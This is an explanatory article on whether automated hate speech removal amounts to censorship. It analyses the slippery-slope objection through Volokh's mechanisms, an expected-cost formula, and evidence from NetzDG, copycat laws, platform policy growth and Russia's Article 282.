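# Censorship or protection? The dispute over automated removal of hate speech

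## What is automated hate speech moderation, and what is the dispute about?

Automated hate speech moderation uses software to find hateful posts on social media and delete them, show them to fewer people or pass them to a human reviewer. Hate speech here means speech that attacks or demeans people because of a group characteristic such as race, religion or sexual orientation. Platforms use software because no workforce could read everything people post. In a single quarter, people put hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Critics regard automated moderation as censorship, or the beginning of it, while defenders regard it as protection for the people whom hateful posts target.

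Automated moderation predates its use against hate speech. Platforms began with spam filters and lists of banned words. In 2009 Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which recognises known images of child sexual abuse by their digital fingerprints (Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). Tools that can assess new material came into wide use around 2017, at first against terrorist content. When the pandemic reduced the number of human moderators in 2020, platforms relied more heavily on these tools. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, argued then that this heavier reliance should be temporary, but by July 2026 it had concluded that automated moderation was permanent.

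### Where the line falls

Hate speech has no agreed definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech*, following the legal scholar Robert Post, lists four possible bases for one: the harm the speech causes, the ideas it conveys, the kind of words it contains, or the injury it does to its target's dignity. These definitions classify the same posts differently. For example, the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh includes the slogan "Arabs out of France" in a list of expressions that various countries have punished or tried to punish. The slogan contains no slur, so a definition based on words does not cover it, though it does cover a slur that members of the targeted group have reclaimed. A definition based on ideas covers the slogan, but anyone applying it must then decide whether politer sentences that convey much the same thing also count. Under a definition based on harm,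 the answer depends on whether the slogan creates an intimidating environment, which varies with the place and the audience. Definitions based on dignity cover speech that undermines a group's standing as social equals, and heated political argument can come close to that. The philosopher Alexander Brown concludes that the term has a family of meanings and that searching for a single one is futile.

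Legislators and companies still have to draw a line between permitted and prohibited speech. Article 20(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, requires states to prohibit by law "any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred" that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. Temperman (2019), in *The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, calls this "an odd human rights clause", and human rights treaties do not usually require bans on speech.

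However, the Rabat Plan of Action, a UN expert document from 2012, proposes a high bar: a statement should meet all six parts of a test before it counts as a crime. The *One-pager on “incitement to hatred”* (2022) lists what a court considers: the social and political context, the speaker's standing with the audience, the speaker's intent (recklessness is not enough), the content and form of the words, how widely they spread, and how likely they were to bring about action against the group. The text of a post reveals little about most of these factors, which matters a good deal when moderation is automated. National laws are often cruder than the test. The free speech organisation ARTICLE 19 warns that confusion about the duty frequently produces vague and overly broad bans.

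In the United States, the First Amendment prevents government from punishing most of what other democracies treat as hate speech, and the country ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights with a reservation to Article 20. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a case about a Ku Klux Klan member's speech, the state may punish advocacy of violence or lawbreaking only where the speaker aims to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the Supreme Court unanimously reaffirmed that the First Amendment has no exception for hate speech. Justice Anthony Kennedy warned that governments can use a law against offensive speech to target minority and dissenting views.

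Platform rules forbid much speech that both bodies of law would permit. Meta's *Hateful conduct*, the policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, defines hateful conduct as a direct attack on people, rather than concepts or institutions, based on characteristics such as race, national origin, religion, caste, disability or gender identity. The more severe tier of violations includes slurs, comparisons with vermin or disease, and Holocaust denial; the less severe tier includes insults and calls for exclusion. Users may quote a slur to condemn it or apply it to themselves, but Meta may remove the post if their intention is unclear. Meta can also change the policy whenever it chooses. An earlier version listed "I hate" and "I don't like" as forbidden expressions when used about a protected group, but Meta has since removed both from the list.

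Whether the slogan about Arabs and France is prohibited therefore depends on which law or platform policy applies. A state applying Article 20(2) would need to show intent and a reasonable probability of action against the group. An American prosecutor could almost never bring charges over it. Meta's reviewers could delete it immediately as a call for exclusion, unless they read it as part of a political discussion of immigration, which the policy allows to some extent.

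### One post through the system

Suppose someone posts that slogan on a large platform. A detector, a program that estimates whether a post is hateful, gives the text a score between 0 and 1, say 0.82. The platform acts if the score is above a set threshold, and it may set different thresholds for different actions. Kayyali describes hate speech systems that send a post to a human reviewer at a lower level of confidence and delete it automatically only at a very high one.

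To use invented figures, the platform might automatically delete posts that score above 0.95, send those between 0.75 and 0.95 to a reviewer, filter those between 0.60 and 0.75, and leave the rest alone. Filtering, also called downranking, means hiding a post or showing it to fewer people without deleting it. The slogan, which scored 0.82, goes to a reviewer, who may leave it up after finding that the author was quoting a chant from a march in order to condemn it. If the platform had set the threshold for automatic removal at 0.80, it would have deleted the post before anyone reviewed it, even though the detector's score was the same.

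A post that gets past the filters may still be reviewed later if other users report it. Meta moved toward relying more on such reports in January 2025, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would require much higher confidence before its filters removed content, and would wait for a report before acting on less severe violations.

### Counting the mistakes

If a platform has ten posts and four break its rules, the base rate, the share of all posts that are violations before any filtering, is 40%. If the platform then removes two of the violations and a harmless joke between friends, the joke is a false positive, a permitted post wrongly acted on. The two violations it missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of removed posts that were violations, here two out of three, or 67%. Recall is the share of all violations that the platform removed, here two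 out of four, or 50%.

These counts use the platform's rules as the standard. A removal can be correct by that standard and still take down speech that the law protects, so a company and its critics can disagree about whether the same deletion was an error.

Published figures often measure accuracy instead, which is the share of all decisions that were right, seven out of ten in the example. If only one post in a thousand were a violation, a program that never removed anything would be 99.9% accurate. Kayyali warns that a company advertising a classifier as "99% accurate" may mean accuracy, precision or recall.

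Meta reports what it calls enforcement precision, saying that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Precision usually means the percentage of removals that were correct. If a platform with a million posts removed 2,000 of them, half wrongly, its mistakes would come to 0.1% of all posts, but its precision would be 50%.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* also gives a "proactive rate", the share of the violating content it acted on that the company found before any user reported it. EFF recalls that Zuckerberg gave the US Senate a similar figure in 2018, saying that AI had flagged 99% of the ISIS and Al Qaida content Facebook took down, before any person saw it. This figure leaves out everything that Facebook never removed, so it does not measure recall, though it is easy to mistake for it.

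### From labelled examples to written policies

For most of this history, the detector was a trained classifier. People label a large number of posts as hateful or acceptable, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its output matches their labels. The classifier is therefore trained on the labellers' interpretation of the policy, not on the policy's text. When the company changes a rule, it generally has to collect new labels and retrain the classifier. Detection tends to be poor in languages with few labelled posts.

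A large language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can take the written policy as input along with the post and return a judgement with reasons. Staff can then change a rule by editing the text, although the model may not apply the policy as its drafters intended. These models also widen language coverage. Meta (2026) says its newer systems work in the languages of 98% of people online, whereas its earlier systems covered around 80 languages. Meta set up the Oversight Board to review its moderation decisions. The Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) names fewer wrongful removals and better explanations to users among the potential benefits. It lists bias, invented output, and trouble with sarcasm, humour and coded language among the risks.

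In early 2025, Meta was using language models to give a second opinion before some removals. By June 2026, AI did half of the company's content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). Meta planned for AI to do more than 90% of the review for certain content formats by the end of that year, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026).

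Meta and some of its employees disagree about how well the new systems work. In Meta's latest tests, they made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarises what employees told the Guardian, which was that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and often take down posts that should stay. Both accounts could be true, because the systems could do better than human reviewers on average but worse in particular languages. Meta's figures also do not isolate hate speech.

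### What people mean by censorship

The word "censorship" covers at least three practices in this debate. In state censorship, a government forbids the expression and punishes the speaker or orders the material blocked. In the second half of 2025, Meta restricted more than 27 million items that complied with its own rules because they broke a country's law. That figure covers all subjects, not just hate speech. A few countries legally require Meta to apply the restrictions automatically.

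State pressure is less direct. Officials push a company to remove speech they may have no power to ban. The US government settled a lawsuit over this in 2026 on terms that bar agencies from threatening penalties, according to a Reuters headline in the notes to *For Meta or Worse*, an episode of the podcast Ctrl-Alt-Speech.

Lastly, a company may enforce its own rules. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* recounts that Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X, has called this kind of moderation "censorship". The First Amendment restrains government, so it gives an American user no claim against a private platform that deletes a post on its own initiative. In practice the categories overlap, in large part because of European law.

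Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, known as NetzDG, required platforms with more than two million users in Germany to handle complaints under 22 existing criminal provisions, including incitement to hatred and insult. It created no new speech offences. Platforms had to remove "manifestly unlawful" content within 24 hours and other illegal content within seven days, or risk fines of up to €50 million. Critics feared that the short deadlines and heavy fines would lead companies to delete lawful posts, and objected to companies doing the work of courts. Tworek and Leerssen (2019), in *An Analysis of Germany’s NetzDG Law*, found that the big platforms checked each complaint against their own rules first, and that most of Google's removals were based on those rules. The law's main effect may therefore have been to make platforms enforce their own rules faster. Germany replaced most of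 NetzDG in 2024, when European Union rules took over.

Those rules are the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024. It leaves the definition of illegal content to other EU and national law. Platforms must give people a way to report illegal content, explain to users why they removed or restricted a post, and hear appeals. Services with at least 45 million users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks they create, including risks to free expression. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover. Kayyali sees a tension between the EU's push for more automation and its expectation that platforms protect fundamental rights while using it.

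### The two positions

Critics argue that once systems for suppressing hateful speech exist, companies and governments will gradually extend them to speech that should be free (the domino-effect objection). They also say the software already removes legitimate posts because it handles context poorly. Some would accept automation if companies used it only where they have good reason to be confident in its accuracy, a condition York and McSherry (2026) set out for EFF in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*.

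Defenders of automated removal argue that hateful posts do documented harm to the people they target, some of whom withdraw from public life to avoid further abuse, and that choosing to leave such a post up also harms people. They think a platform can act on a defined class of attacks and still leave room for legitimate argument if it makes exceptions for condemnation and satire and has a way to correct mistakes.

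## How is the domino effect supposed to work?

The domino-effect objection is a prediction about what people will do once they have started removing hateful posts by machine. A critic can agree that a particular post is worthless, and that deleting it would do some good, and still oppose the deletion because of what may follow. The argument has four premises:

1. Removing hateful posts by machine (step A) may do some good in itself.
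2. Taking step A makes the suppression of speech that should be free (outcome B) more likely.
3. B is bad enough to outweigh the benefit of A.
4. Nobody can reliably keep A and B apart.

The critic concludes that platforms should not take step A.

"Domino effect" is the everyday name for a causal slippery slope, in which one event helps cause the next. In the classic example, supporters of the Vietnam War argued that if Vietnam fell to the Communists, Cambodia would follow, and eventually the rest of East Asia. They offered little evidence that one country's fall would lead to the next, and many people came to see the argument as a scare tactic.

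The objection only has to claim that B becomes more likely, not that it is inevitable. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) uses the term for any case in which a decision that someone might like ends up "materially increasing the probability" that other people will do something that person opposes. The critic must still say what B is. In *The Right to Be Despicable*, Klein reports that opponents of hate speech laws fear a governing party could exploit the vague definition of hate speech to prosecute dissidents. B could also be a company starting to delete harsh criticism of immigration policy, which is probably more likely and less terrible.

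### Which kind of slope this is

The economists Rizzo and Whitman report in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* that the philosopher Douglas Walton distinguished four types of slippery slope argument: sorites, precedent, causal, and a "full" type that combines the others.

The sorites type takes its name from the Greek word for a heap. Taking one grain of sand from a heap leaves a heap, so someone who keeps applying that rule must eventually call a single grain a heap. Rizzo and Whitman give a numerical version. Cases lie on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the clearest case for acting, and officials treat two cases as similar if they differ by less than 0.1. After acting on a case at 0.95, they act on one at 0.90, then 0.85. Each comparison looks reasonable, but they eventually act at 0.10, where nobody would have acted at the outset. Rizzo and Whitman expect this to happen more easily when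 the central term is vague and the people applying it hold competing theories of what it means. Hate speech, which has no agreed definition, meets both conditions.

A detector's threshold blocks this chain. If the threshold is 0.80, a post that scores 0.79 stays up, even if it closely resembles one that was removed. But staff can lower the threshold, or label borderline posts more strictly the next time they train the classifier. Rizzo and Whitman warn that a slippery slope eliminated at one level often reappears at a higher one, where people choose the rules.

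Precedent arguments depend on a duty to treat like cases alike. When the village of Skokie, Illinois, tried to stop a Nazi demonstration, a federal appeals court struck down its ordinance in *Collin v. Smith*. The court reasoned that if the "psychic trauma" of Holocaust survivors justified a ban, it would have no principled way to protect speech that merely caused anger or dispute. Platforms have no comparable duty to follow their own past decisions, so the precedent argument is weaker for them than for courts.

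In a causal slope, step A changes the conditions under which other people decide about B, for example by making B cheaper. A doesn't have to resemble B or set a precedent for it, so this can happen even if everyone can see the difference between the two.

Critics often combine the domino effect with two other complaints that don't depend on any later step. The first is a chilling effect, in which people keep lawful opinions to themselves for fear that a platform will delete the post or suspend the account. The second is that detectors produce false positives. Both are problems with step A itself and would remain even if everyone knew that the rules would never widen. Errors could still start a slope if a platform trained its next classifier on its mistaken removals, because the classifier would then be trained to repeat them.

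### How one step could lead to another

Volokh replaced the metaphor with a list of mechanisms. He wrote about voters, legislatures and courts, with examples from gun control and policing, and did not discuss detectors, so applying his mechanisms to moderation is reasoning by analogy. He also did not expect every mechanism to operate in every case. He listed six ways gun registration might lead to confiscation and found only two of them fairly plausible.

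**Lowered cost.** Volokh imagines a vote on street cameras. A fifth of voters want no cameras, a fifth want cameras without face recognition or permanent archives, and three-fifths want cameras with both. In each of the two groups that favour cameras, 30% object to the price. A proposal for the full system would fail with 42% of the vote, while the modest system would get 56%, which Volokh assumes is enough to pass. Once the town has paid for the cameras, the objection to the price disappears and the full system gets 60%. The voters who wanted only the modest system have helped bring about the result they most opposed, even though nobody has changed their mind about surveillance.

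A detector is like the cameras in that it can be reused. Once a company has built a system to score every post, send some to reviewers and delete others, it can apply that system to a new category of speech for much less than the original cost, especially if the detector is a language model that works from a written policy. Lowered cost is therefore the most natural mechanism for the objection. But it also limits how much hate speech removal in particular can be blamed, because platforms had already built automated systems against spam and terrorist content, and a general language model can apply many written policies whether or not anyone has used it against hate speech. If these systems would exist anyway, B would be almost as cheap without step A.

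**Attitude change.** Few people have time to work out whether every rule is justified, so they take a rule's existence as some evidence that the reasoning behind it is sound. They may then accept other rules that seem to rest on the same reasoning, which they often remember in a broader form than the original. Volokh's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, a post on his blog The Volokh Conspiracy, cites Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's remark that free speech would not protect someone "falsely shouting fire in a theater". Volokh's search of US news up to the end of 2001 returned 333 results for versions of the phrase, but only 72 when he added "falsely", the word that limits Holmes's point.

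In the same way, users might remember a rule against attacking people for their religion as a rule against offending the religious, which would cover a cartoon that mocks a prophet. Step A can also make step B look moderate. Volokh describes an experiment in which people split evenly between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one. When the experimenters added an expensive model, more than two and a half times as many people chose the mid-priced camera as the cheap one. Deleting insults might likewise seem extreme on a platform that deletes nothing but reasonable on one that already deletes slurs. However, Volokh expects attitudes to shift most where people trust the institution that made the rule and have no strong views of their own. Neither condition fits the public argument over social media companies and hate speech very well.

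**Small-change tolerance.** Voters and journalists have limited attention and give little of it to minor changes, so a series of small steps can add up to a change that people would have rejected as a single proposal. Danielle Citron, another American law professor, calls gradual extension on platforms "censorship creep". A legislature has to publish and vote on each step, but a platform could lower its threshold for automatic deletion from 0.95 to 0.93 without an announcement, and lower it again a few months later.

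**Enforcement need.** In another of Volokh's examples, some voters would prefer to keep marijuana legal, but once it is banned, they would rather see the ban harshly enforced than flouted. Users get around hate speech rules by misspelling slurs or agreeing on innocent-looking substitutes. To make its rule work, a platform may start deleting the substitutes too, along with posts that use those words in their ordinary sense.

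One supposed cause of the domino effect is **administration cost**. Rules that depend on many facts take a lot of work to apply, so the people who apply them have reason to simplify. Volokh predicts in *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* (The Volokh Conspiracy) that a law against displaying vaguely defined "pornography" will come to cover legitimate art. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, he cites a US city attorney who ordered the removal of an Impressionist painting after a harassment complaint, reasoning that "a naked woman is a naked woman".

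Meta's exceptions for quoted and reclaimed slurs require judging the speaker's intention. Deleting every use of a slur would be simpler. But simplifying a rule can also favour speech. The US Supreme Court once came within one vote of abolishing the obscenity exception to the First Amendment, partly because the test for obscenity was so hard to apply.

**Political momentum.** Legislators cannot measure a campaign's strength directly, so they treat its latest victory as evidence. When the House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a gun control measure, in 1991, supporters said the gun lobby had lost its hold on Congress and looked forward to further controls. Similarly, if a campaign persuades platforms to delete hateful posts, legislators might be more willing to consider its next request. Volokh distinguishes this from a change in actual political power, which would occur here if removals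 silenced some people who would have resisted the next step.

**Demands for equal treatment.** When one group obtains a ban on speech it hates, other groups ask for one too. Volokh calls this "censorship envy". In *Censorship Envy* (The Volokh Conspiracy), he discusses Muslims who argue that European countries that ban Holocaust denial should also ban cartoons of Muhammad. A government that agrees restricts more speech, but refusing gives the group a grievance about unequal treatment in addition to the original offence.

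Such demands sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. After France banned Holocaust denial, Volokh notes, a French court penalised the historian Bernard Lewis for doubting that the Ottoman massacres of Armenians amounted to genocide. In Britain, a woman brought a private prosecution against a gallery over a statue of Christ, saying the gallery would not have insulted Muslims in that way, and the courts apparently rejected her complaint. Platforms can easily grant such demands, because protecting another group may only require adding a line to the policy. Some of these extensions would be corrections rather than instances of B, since a group left off the original list may suffer the same attacks as the groups on it.

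### Testing the argument with numbers

A plausible mechanism shows that step A could raise the probability of B. It does not show that the rise is large enough to matter. Volokh breaks the decision into three questions: how much one likes A, how much one dislikes B, and how likely A is to lead others to support B. Putting these in terms of expected cost gives a test. Step A is worth taking if:

benefit of A > [P(B given A) − P(B without A)] × cost of B

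P stands for probability. The benefit is net of the immediate costs of A, including wrongful removals and any chilling effect. The formula subtracts the probability of B without A because platforms and governments might suppress legitimate speech even if nobody built a hate speech detector.

Suppose, in invented units, that removing hateful posts has a benefit of 10 and that B would cost 500.

| Chance of B without A | Chance of B with A | Rise | Expected cost of the rise | Take step A? |
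|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5% | 1 percentage point | 5 | Yes |
| 4% | 8% | 4 percentage points | 20 | No |

B is equally bad in both rows, so whether the step is worthwhile depends on how much it raises the probability of B. It breaks even at a rise of two percentage points. Someone who skipped the subtraction in the first row would multiply 5% by 500, get 25, and wrongly reject a step with a benefit of 10. Of that 25, 20 is a risk that people face whether or not the platform acts.

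The severity of B still matters, because it determines how large a rise in B's probability anyone should accept. If the harm from B were 5,000 instead of 500, the break-even point would fall to a fifth of a percentage point. Volokh makes a similar point in The Volokh Conspiracy: a very bad B can be a reason to oppose A even if A is unlikely to lead to it. But if B is exactly as likely with A as without it, B is no reason to oppose A, however bad it would be.

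Long chains of dominoes need particular care because each uncertain step makes the outcome less likely. If B is four steps away and each step has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the chance of reaching B by that route is about 6%. A story with many vivid steps may be less probable than a short one but feel more convincing.

Nobody has reliable figures to put into the formula. Volokh concedes that researchers often struggle to tell whether A caused B or B would have happened anyway. The dispute therefore depends partly on who has to prove their case when the probabilities are unknown. Even without figures, the formula helps identify useful evidence. An example of a government suppressing legitimate speech is relevant to how harmful B would be, but it supports the objection to step A only if automated removal of hate speech made the suppression more likely.

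### Replies to the objection

Many people treat slippery slope arguments as a fallacy. In *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*, Walton (2015) observed that scholars had classified these arguments in detail but lacked a clear example of one that seemed reasonable, which he set out to supply. Volokh answers that the charge of fallacy succeeds only against the claim that A logically must lead to B. The claim that A makes B more likely is an ordinary prediction, which may be right or wrong. A slippery slope argument therefore need not be fallacious, but critics of automated removal still have to show a mechanism. Volokh himself thinks that people who warn of a slippery slope without explaining how the slide would happen deserve their bad reputation.

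Defenders of removal can also dispute the premise that nobody can keep A and B apart. Deleting a racial slur is plainly different from deleting an opinion about immigration, and a platform that can stop now should be able to stop later. Volokh replies that different people will make the later decision, so whether they will choose to draw a sensible line matters more than whether one exists. Rizzo and Whitman add that later decision makers still have free will, but earlier decisions change their incentives. This reply applies well to platforms, since an advocacy group that supports the removal of slurs has no vote on the company's next policy. A change of control can also lead to less removal, as when Twitter passed to an owner who calls much moderation censorship.

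Supporters of A can try to build stopping points in advance. A constitutional right that rules out B lets people support A with less fear that B will follow, which is why Volokh thinks firm limits on government can make modest regulation easier to pass. The First Amendment does this in the United States, but only for state censorship. Supporters can also make B harder to carry out. In the camera example, the town could buy equipment that does not work with face recognition. A platform could use a narrow classifier instead of a general language model, or require outside approval before adding a category. Rizzo and Whitman discuss similar devices, such as arbitrary cut-offs and supermajority votes, and regard none as foolproof. Under the formula, a stopping point only has to bring the rise in probability below the break-even level.

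Critics of Germany's NetzDG applied the objection to other countries. They allowed that such a law might be acceptable in Germany but feared that undemocratic governments would use it as an excuse to suppress their opponents. The reply is that the danger comes from the lack of a constitutional democracy around the law, and that critics seldom cite Austria's similar law as a problem. German institutions did check one extension of NetzDG. In 2020 parliament voted to make platforms report certain illegal posts to the federal police, but its own research service then judged core provisions probably unconstitutional, and the president withheld his signature pending a review. These checks don't restrain governments elsewhere. But a government that wants to suppress its opponents might well do so without a German example to cite, in which case NetzDG would add little to the probability of suppression.

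People may also disagree about whether B is bad. Some commentators once dismissed as nonsense the claim that hate crime laws would lead to gay marriage. In *Baker v. State*, the Vermont Supreme Court then held that the state must give same-sex couples all or most of the rights of married couples, and it cited Vermont's hate crime law among the signs that state policy had changed. Volokh concludes that the prediction had some basis, although the court might have ruled the same way without those laws. He also acknowledges that many people think the outcome was good. Rizzo and Whitman use the term "presentism objection" for the general worry that a decision that looks wrong today may look right to the people who make it later. They reply that people can still judge possible futures by their current values. Even so, a critic who counts every later addition to a hate speech policy as B assumes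 that each one would be a mistake.

Finally, the objection tends to rest on the assumption that inaction is safe. Volokh acknowledges in a footnote that refusing A can bring about B, for instance by provoking a political backlash. Alarm can also produce broader measures. The German government proposed stricter rules, including the reporting duty, after a right-wing extremist attacked a synagogue in Halle in 2019. This does not establish that weak moderation caused the attack or the new rules, but it makes it plausible that a public angry about hateful posts would accept a harsher law than one that thought platforms were dealing with them. Inaction could also shift attitudes, if users concluded that a slur was acceptable because it stayed up.

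The formula can allow for this possibility. Suppose a sweeping censorship law had a 6% chance of passing if platforms left hateful posts up and a 4% chance if they removed them. If the harm from B is still 500, step A would reduce the expected harm from censorship by 10, which would be added to A's original benefit of 10.

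## Has suppression in fact spread from hate speech to other speech?

Rules against hateful speech have grown since about 2010, and some governments have used such rules against their critics. But the domino-effect objection holds only if suppression spread because somebody had started removing hate speech. Most of the evidence concerns laws or platforms' own rules, whereas the objection is about automated removal.

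### European pressure on platforms

In 2008 the US senator Joseph Lieberman demanded that YouTube take down hundreds of Al-Qaeda training videos. YouTube deleted eighty under its own rules and left many others up. Citron (2018), in *Extremist Speech, Compelled Conformity, and Censorship Creep*, argues that European officials later won the concessions that Lieberman could not. After the terrorist attacks of 2015, they threatened platforms with civil and criminal penalties. In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed with the European Commission to review reports of hate speech within 24 hours and delete whatever broke their terms of service.

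The Commission published its first check that December. Twelve organisations had reported posts over six weeks. The companies had reviewed 40% of the reports within 24 hours and removed 28% of the reported material. The commissioner responsible, Vera Jourová, warned that the companies would have to act quickly to show that legislation was unnecessary. They had just announced a shared database of digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos. Six months earlier they had resisted the idea, partly because they feared governments would try to use it to silence critics.

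Citron calls the next stage censorship creep. Officials began pressing for action on "online radicalization" and "fake news", including material that broke no existing European law. Because terms of service apply worldwide, a concession made in Brussels could lead to the removal of posts in countries where no official had asked for it.

Citron built this account from official statements, company announcements and press reports, and compared it with earlier policy changes. Safety staff had told interviewers in 2010 and 2011 that their companies banned hate speech out of a sense of responsibility and to satisfy advertisers and advocacy groups. Campaigners against nude images posted without consent had no power to fine companies, and they waited years for the big platforms to act. The contrast supports her view that the companies gave way to threats in 2016.

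It is weaker evidence that suppression spread. She mostly documents a widening of officials' demands, and she treats the loss of political criticism as a future danger. The database was meant for the most extreme terrorist material, and each company was supposed to check an entry against its own rules before deleting anything. Terrorism also drove the demands at least as much as hate speech did, so nobody can tell from this history what would have happened without the concern about hate speech.

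PhotoDNA, Microsoft's system for detecting child abuse images, inspired the terrorism database. This reuse fits the argument that a tool built to remove one kind of content makes it easier to remove another. But the technique passed from child abuse images to terrorist content without being applied to hate speech in between.

### Laws on the German model

The most frequently cited evidence for a domino effect between countries comes from Justitia, a Danish think tank that promotes free speech and the rule of law. In *The Digital Berlin Wall*, Mchangama and Fiss (2019) found laws or bills in at least 13 countries, as well as in the EU, that resembled Germany's NetzDG in holding platforms liable for illegal posts they fail to remove. Ten months later, Mchangama and Alkiviadou (2020) found 11 more countries in a sequel. Justitia had meanwhile added Egypt to the first list, which brought the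 total to 25 countries.

Some of these laws have little to do with hate speech. Malaysia passed an Anti-Fake News Act in April 2018, and the responsible minister defended it by saying that Germany had "its own anti-fake news law", although NetzDG does not specifically cover false news. That same month a man was convicted over a YouTube video claiming that police had taken 50 minutes to respond to a shooting, when police said they had taken eight. In Venezuela, a law passed at the end of 2017 gives social networks six hours to remove hate speech and punishes incitement to hatred with 10 to 20 years in prison. Kenya's 2017 guidelines require platforms to take down accounts that spread "undesirable political contents" within 24 hours.

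It is unclear how much of this Germany caused. Of the 11 countries in the second report, four (Kyrgyzstan, Brazil, Austria and Turkey) referred to NetzDG in the law, the bill or official statements. Two had an indirect link, and for the other five the report found no direct link beyond the theme and content of the measure. Even an explicit reference proves only that politicians found the German example useful in argument. But a government can also copy a law without acknowledging it, so four may be too low.

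Some of the timing fits poorly with the claim that NetzDG caused restrictions elsewhere. Kenya issued its guidelines in June 2017, shortly after the German government presented its bill and half a year before NetzDG took effect. Vietnam had long punished bloggers harshly. Mchangama and Fiss concede that several countries on their list already had draconian restrictions and could have tightened them without NetzDG, and Mchangama and Alkiviadou write that it "would be misleading" to blame Germany for laws in authoritarian states. They claim that NetzDG supplied a template and a justification.

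A count of similar laws also has no comparison group, so it can't show how many of them resulted from NetzDG. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 25 of 100 countries passed such laws after NetzDG. The count would be 25 whether the German law led to five of them or 20, with the rest passing anyway. A better estimate would need the rate at which governments were adopting such laws before 2017, and even that would be hard to interpret, because social media, and official alarm about it, were growing everywhere at the same time.

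Not all of the laws lasted. By the time of the second report, France's law had been found unconstitutional and Malaysia had repealed its own after a change of government, though the total of 25 still includes both. These reversals affected only those two laws, and French and Malaysian courts and voters cannot protect people in Venezuela.

NetzDG relied on complaints and did not order platforms to scan posts. A draft that the Indian government published in December 2018 fits better with the objection that automated removal spreads from hate speech to other speech. It would have required platforms to use automated tools to find and remove unlawful content, and the prohibited categories extended far beyond hate speech to "blasphemous" and "disparaging" information. However, the draft did not mention NetzDG, and the German law lacked the draft's most worrying feature, the requirement to use automated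 tools.

### The growth of platform rules

Platforms' hate speech rules have clearly broadened. In *Scope Creep*, Mchangama, Fanlo and Alkiviadou (2023) collected the hate speech policies of Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, Snapchat, TikTok, Tumblr, Twitter and YouTube since each platform's founding. The average number of protected characteristics, the group traits that a policy names, more than doubled after 2010. Some policies added caste, pregnancy, veteran status and being a victim of a major event. Policies also came to forbid more kinds of content. Early ones prohibited racist speech or the promotion of hatred, and later ones added harmful stereotypes, conspiracy theories and curses aimed at protected groups.

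The finding is easier to check than most claims in this dispute because it rests on published texts, but it is harder to interpret. Adding caste, which protects Dalits at the bottom of the South Asian caste order, looks like the correction of an omission. A ban on stereotypes or conspiracy theories is closer to the outcome critics fear, because it covers claims about the world, some of them political. The average number of protected characteristics cannot be used to distinguish these two kinds of change. Snapchat and TikTok did not exist in 2010, so the earlier and later averages describe different sets of companies.

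Mchangama and colleagues say they mapped the changes without assessing the causes. Each rule may have made the next seem normal. Or companies may have responded each time to outside pressure, such as the 2020 advertising boycott of Facebook, which more than 1,200 businesses and civil society groups joined. In that case, earlier rules need not have contributed to later ones.

Enforcement grew along with the rules. According to Mchangama and Alkiviadou, Facebook removed 2.5 million items for hate speech in the first quarter of 2018 and more than 20 million in the second quarter of 2020. Over the same period, the share that its software found before any user complained rose from 38% to 94.5%. Facebook deleted or blocked only 2,308 items in response to NetzDG complaints in the first half of 2020. Mchangama and Alkiviadou infer that pressure from NetzDG and the laws modeled on it worked mainly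 through platforms' own rules, which fits what Tworek and Leerssen found in Germany. But better software, or heavier reliance on it during the pandemic, would produce the same rise. The more than 20 million removals were all for hate speech as Facebook defined it, though Facebook had broadened that definition.

Platforms can also narrow their rules, as Meta did in January 2025. The domino-effect objection may still hold despite such a reversal, but critics can no longer treat the growth up to 2023 as irreversible.

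### Russia's Article 282

In Russia, the abuse is beyond doubt. Article 282 of its Criminal Code punishes people for inciting hatred or humiliating others on grounds such as race, religion or membership of a "social group". The term "social group" can be stretched to cover almost anyone, including the police.

After police action at a local newspaper during an election campaign, Savva Terentyev, a blogger in the Komi Republic, wrote that he hated the police and that every Russian city should have an oven, "like at Auschwitz", for burning "infidel cops". A Russian court gave him a suspended one-year sentence for inciting hatred against a social group. The Strasbourg court ruled that the conviction violated his freedom of expression, according to Voorhoof's *European Court of Human Rights* (2018). The judges read the oven as a provocative metaphor about corrupt officers and warned that loosely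 drafted laws against hatred invite selective enforcement.

Russia partly decriminalised Article 282 at the end of 2018, under public pressure. A first offence normally became an administrative matter, and a second within a year brought criminal charges. The human rights ombudsman and the president's own Human Rights Council had also proposed deleting the words "social group", but lawmakers ignored them, according to SOVA Center's *Inappropriate Enforcement of Anti-Extremist Legislation in Russia in 2018* (2019). SOVA is a Moscow organisation that monitors racism and the misuse of anti-extremism laws, and the Russian state has labelled it a foreign agent.

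Prosecutions continued. For the years 2018 to 2023, the Russian news outlet Proekt counted 948 people criminally charged under Article 282 and 4,995 fined for administrative offences (cited in Mchangama and Kosseff, 2026, *How Hate-Speech Laws Crush Dissent Everywhere*). These totals do not separate dissidents from people who called for attacks on migrants.

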